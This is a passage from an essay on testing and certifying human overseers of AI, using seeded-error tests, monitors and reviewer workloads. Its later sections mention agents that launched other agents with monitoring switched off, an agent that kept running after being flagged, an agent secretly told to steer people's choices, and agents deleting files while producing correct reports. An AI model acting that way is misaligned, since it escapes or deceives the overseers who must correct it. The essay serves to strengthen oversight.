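If the test contains ten errors, more than a third of people whose true detection rate is 60% would pass. The hospital could protect patients better by using 50 errors and raising the pass mark to 80%. Only 8% of people with a true rate of 70% would then pass, but 42% of those with a true rate of 80% would fail.

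Retakes weaken any test. Someone with a true rate of 60% has a 10% chance of passing the 50-error test at a mark of 70%, but a 26% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The hospital can avoid this by combining the results of all attempts.

Some real tests are very short. *SafeTutors* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI tutors, required annotators to judge at least eight of ten items correctly. Someone guessing by coin toss would have about a 5% chance of passing, and someone who is right 70% of the time would have a 38% chance.

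Waiting for real errors would take far longer than planting errors. If 1% of drafts are wrong, a doctor has to check about 5,000 to see 50 real errors. At 40 drafts a day, that is 125 working days, and somebody else would have to recheck all 5,000 to find the errors the doctor missed.

### When to test again

Overseers need a new test when the model changes, because they may have learned to recognise only the old model's mistakes. For example, one expert at spotting AI-written articles missed most of the articles written by a newer model. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that it is still unclear how often organisations should test, and whether staff changes should also trigger a test.

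A hospital could hold a full test every year and a shorter one, built from the new model's mistakes, after each major update. But short tests reveal only large changes. If a doctor catches 80% of 50 errors one year and 60% the next, the 20-point fall is only slightly larger than the margin of error, which is nearly 18 points. A 10-point fall could easily be due to chance.

Planting known errors in live work can check overseers between tests. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of public comments on Bangladesh's July Uprising, mixed items with known answers into annotators' work at a rate of 2%. Annotators who did badly had to stop, retrain and qualify again, and the researchers reviewed the affected batches. At the same rate, a doctor who checks 40 drafts a day would see 50 planted errors in about three months. If the doctor did badly, the hospital could recheck the drafts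 that doctor had recently approved.

### Are seeded errors like real ones?

Test designers tend to leave out the hardest errors. In their study of teaching videos, Dong and colleagues altered 34 AI ratings but later excluded eight, either because experts had no clear consensus or because finding the error required knowledge from outside the video. Excluding them made the marking fairer but probably made the test easier than real oversight. A test built from past mistakes has a similar gap, since it cannot include mistakes that nobody noticed.

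Errors that people invent for a test may also be unlike the ones overseers need to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems are likely to make errors that do not resemble human errors and that reviewers may struggle to identify. Oversight research has a related weakness. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks.

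The hospital can check whether its seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones by asking specialists to recheck a random sample of ordinary drafts. If doctors catch 80% of seeded errors but only 40% of the real ones that specialists find, the seeded errors are too easy. The sample has to be large, since 2,000 drafts would contain only about 20 real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep similar records of defects in their AI systems' work, including how serious each defect was, how long it took to find and whether a person had reviewed the work.

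### Effort, leaks and workload

Like forensic examiners, overseers may try harder in a test. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that seeded tests therefore probably overstate how much reviewers catch. One AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues knowingly accepted work without checking it properly, and called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Such a person could pass a test and still approve everything in their daily work.

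A fail is therefore more informative than a pass, because someone who misses half the errors while trying hard is unlikely to do better when tired. Planting unannounced errors in live work measures everyday effort more accurately, but the software must withdraw each altered draft after the doctor has judged it, before a wrong dose can reach a patient.

Frequent seeding can also raise the catch rate without improving skill. Planted weapons can have the same effect at airports. Suppose 1% of real drafts are wrong and seeded errors make up another 2% of the work. An overseer with a d' of 2 who sets their criterion to maximize correct verdicts would catch about 23% of errors with seeding and 10% without it. A hospital that seeded errors for a month before an inspection and then stopped would therefore report a catch rate that no longer applied.

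Test items can leak as well. If a doctor with a true catch rate of 60% has already seen 15 of the 50 errors, they will catch those 15 and, on average, 21 of the other 35, which makes 36, or 72%, and a pass. The hospital can reduce the risk by drawing each test from a large collection of errors and regularly adding new ones. It also has to supervise the test to stop candidates from consulting another AI, unless it chooses to allow this because they will do the same at work.

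Even an excellent overseer will fail if the workload is too heavy. Suppose a doctor catches 80% of errors when they spend six minutes on each draft. At that pace, 40 drafts take four hours. If the hospital sends 160 drafts in the same four hours, the doctor might check 40 properly and approve the rest unread, which would cut the catch rate to 20%. A test result should therefore include the pace at which the person worked. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

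### When nobody has the answer key

Overseers increasingly have to judge work that they could not do themselves or that experts disagree about. For *GDPval*, a test of AI on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare pieces of work such as reports and spreadsheets. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

Suppose every comparison had one right answer and two possible verdicts, and the experts' mistakes were unrelated. An agreement rate of 71% would then mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time. If the hospital marked a flawless overseer against one such expert, the overseer would appear to be wrong in 18% of cases. Under the same assumptions, a majority verdict would be right 92% of the time with three experts and 96% with five. Real panels would be less accurate because experts share some blind spots. Some of their disagreement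 may also be about style, where neither side is wrong.

Test designers can sometimes use questions whose answers became known later. For example, an AI lab could ask its overseers to judge an AI's predictions about experiments that another team has since finished but not published. The lab could also ask junior staff to judge work that is too hard for them but not for a specialist, who would have the answers. This would show how well people can oversee work above their own level, though perhaps not work above everyone's level.

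An overseer can also check the parts of a task that have clear answers. Someone reviewing an AI-written research paper can rerun the code, recompute the totals and open the cited sources. In mathematics, a computer can do most of the checking. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents generated 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, while resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Reading that much text would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work. But a computer verified the result, so a human overseer mainly has to confirm that the verified statement is the one mathematicians wanted to settle.

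Most research has no such verifier. A study of a new safety technique could have correct code and accurate figures but measure the wrong thing. A reviewer who passed a test on the checkable parts might miss that mistake, so anyone reporting the result should state which kinds of error the test covered.

### What AI labs could do

AI developers already test many of their raters, the people whose scores they use to train or evaluate models. Some developers also require experience. For *GDPval*, a test of AI on professional work, OpenAI required the experts who wrote tasks to have at least four years' experience in their occupation, and they had 14 on average. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. *Xpertbench* (2026), a similar test, required at least three years' experience, an examination in the field and a trial task that a senior expert reviewed.

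Other projects test raters on items with known answers. *MENLO* (2025), which evaluates how natural AI responses sound in 47 languages, required 80% accuracy on practice items, and raters who scored lower had to retrain. For *SAM Audio* (2025), which describes an AI model that separates sounds, candidates rated 40 samples that experts had already scored. The researchers estimated each person's pattern of mistakes and chose the 128 whose scores they expected to be most accurate. A hospital could use the same method to find a doctor who catches missing allergies but overlooks wrong doses, and pair them with someone who has the opposite weakness.

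Labs can also monitor raters without knowing the right answers, by looking for unusual behaviour. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), the qualifying quiz covered only three stories, but after every batch the researchers checked how long each rater took and how often they agreed with others. They replaced about 360 responses. This kind of monitoring takes less work than seeding errors, but it would not reveal a mistake that all the raters made.

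The people who review AI agents for dangerous behaviour seem to face less testing than these raters. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week. After further automated filtering, people review about 50. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate this human review, and OpenAI has listed reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of such reviewers at any lab.

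A lab could start by adding two seeded cases to each week's 50 cases. After 25 weeks it would have 50 results, enough to estimate the whole team's catch rate to within about 11 percentage points if the rate was near 80%. That would not be enough to judge each reviewer. The lab could then publish the team's catch rate and false-alarm rate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, already recommends that labs state human graders' qualifications and any training. Readers would learn more if labs also reported how accurate the graders were.

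A competence test cannot show whether someone is trustworthy. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. A saboteur could get an excellent score on the test and then approve whatever they liked, so labs also need background checks and second reviewers.

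### What regulators could do

Regulators could require organisations to show how well their overseers perform. Alternatively, an auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that an overseer has had training and has access to a stop button. Langer and colleagues point out that checklists are cheap but can let an organisation comply without effective oversight, while realistic tests require money and expertise that small firms may lack. They suggest that auditors start with a checklist and add a test if the result is unclear.

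Accredited test providers could spread the cost by building one test for hospitals that use the same drafting tool, so a small clinic would not need its own psychologists. An independent provider would also have less reason to choose easy-to-spot errors for the test than a company that wants its own staff to pass. The regulator could require each provider to show that its scores predict how many errors people catch in live work.

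Auditors would then need to check that the people who took the test are the ones on duty, that they work at about the same pace as in the test, and that the organisation has not hidden failed attempts. American regulators already use this kind of evidence elsewhere. Clinical laboratories and DNA analysts, for example, have to take proficiency tests, and laboratories that do badly may face sanctions.

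Pistillo and colleagues propose that a US government centre develop a standard for AI labs to report the share of deliberately planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, that gets past both automated monitors and human reviewers. Testing the whole process shows which part to improve. Suppose monitors flag 90% of flaws, a filter passes 60% of those to a person, and the person recognises 80% of the flaws they see. The process then catches 43% of all flaws. Raising the person's catch rate to 95% would increase the total to 51%, while having the filter pass on 90% of flagged flaws would increase it to 65%.

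### The case against certifying individuals

Critics could reasonably argue that certification would improve the wrong part of the system. If a reviewer sees only 50 of 100,000 cases a week, even a perfect one cannot catch a problem in the rest. A certificate may also make it easier to blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can turn overseers into scapegoats by giving them responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

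Some errors may be impossible for any reviewer to catch. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites a study in which ten experts judged deceptive reports about cyber threats to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones, which implies a d' of about zero. If every candidate did that badly, an employer couldn't certify anyone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to supervise agents while they work. For instance, an agent might delete files it should have kept and still produce a correct report.

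Automated checks can cover much more of the work. OpenAI says, according to IT Brief UK, that over five months and tens of millions of coding sessions, its monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as others they had not. That comparison includes only the problems employees noticed, so it does not show what both missed. Monitors can also share blind spots with the agents they watch, and OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring switched off.

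Organisations can also ask people to make fewer decisions. Someone who approves 200 actions a day at two minutes each could instead spend 40 minutes on each of ten important ones. The organisation could let the AI agent take harmless or reversible actions without approval, block the most dangerous ones automatically, and leave people to make decisions such as whether to release a new model.

Speed matters too. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. A test of whether the reviewer could recognise the problem would not have measured that delay. Automatically pausing the agent during the review might have prevented it.

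These arguments are strong against certifying someone to approve hundreds of routine actions a day, but weaker for the few decisions that remain with people, because each mistake then matters more. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Some might have chosen it anyway, but the result suggests that more time and fewer decisions do not guarantee independent judgment. The researchers propose planting flawed proposals among the decisions labs reserve for people, and reporting how many of them people reject.

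Such decisions may be too rare to give a precise score. If a senior manager makes 20 a year and two contain seeded errors, reaching 50 errors would take 25 years. A lab would have to add simulated decisions, as nuclear regulators do with emergencies, and judge managers partly by whether they ask for the evidence that would expose the error.
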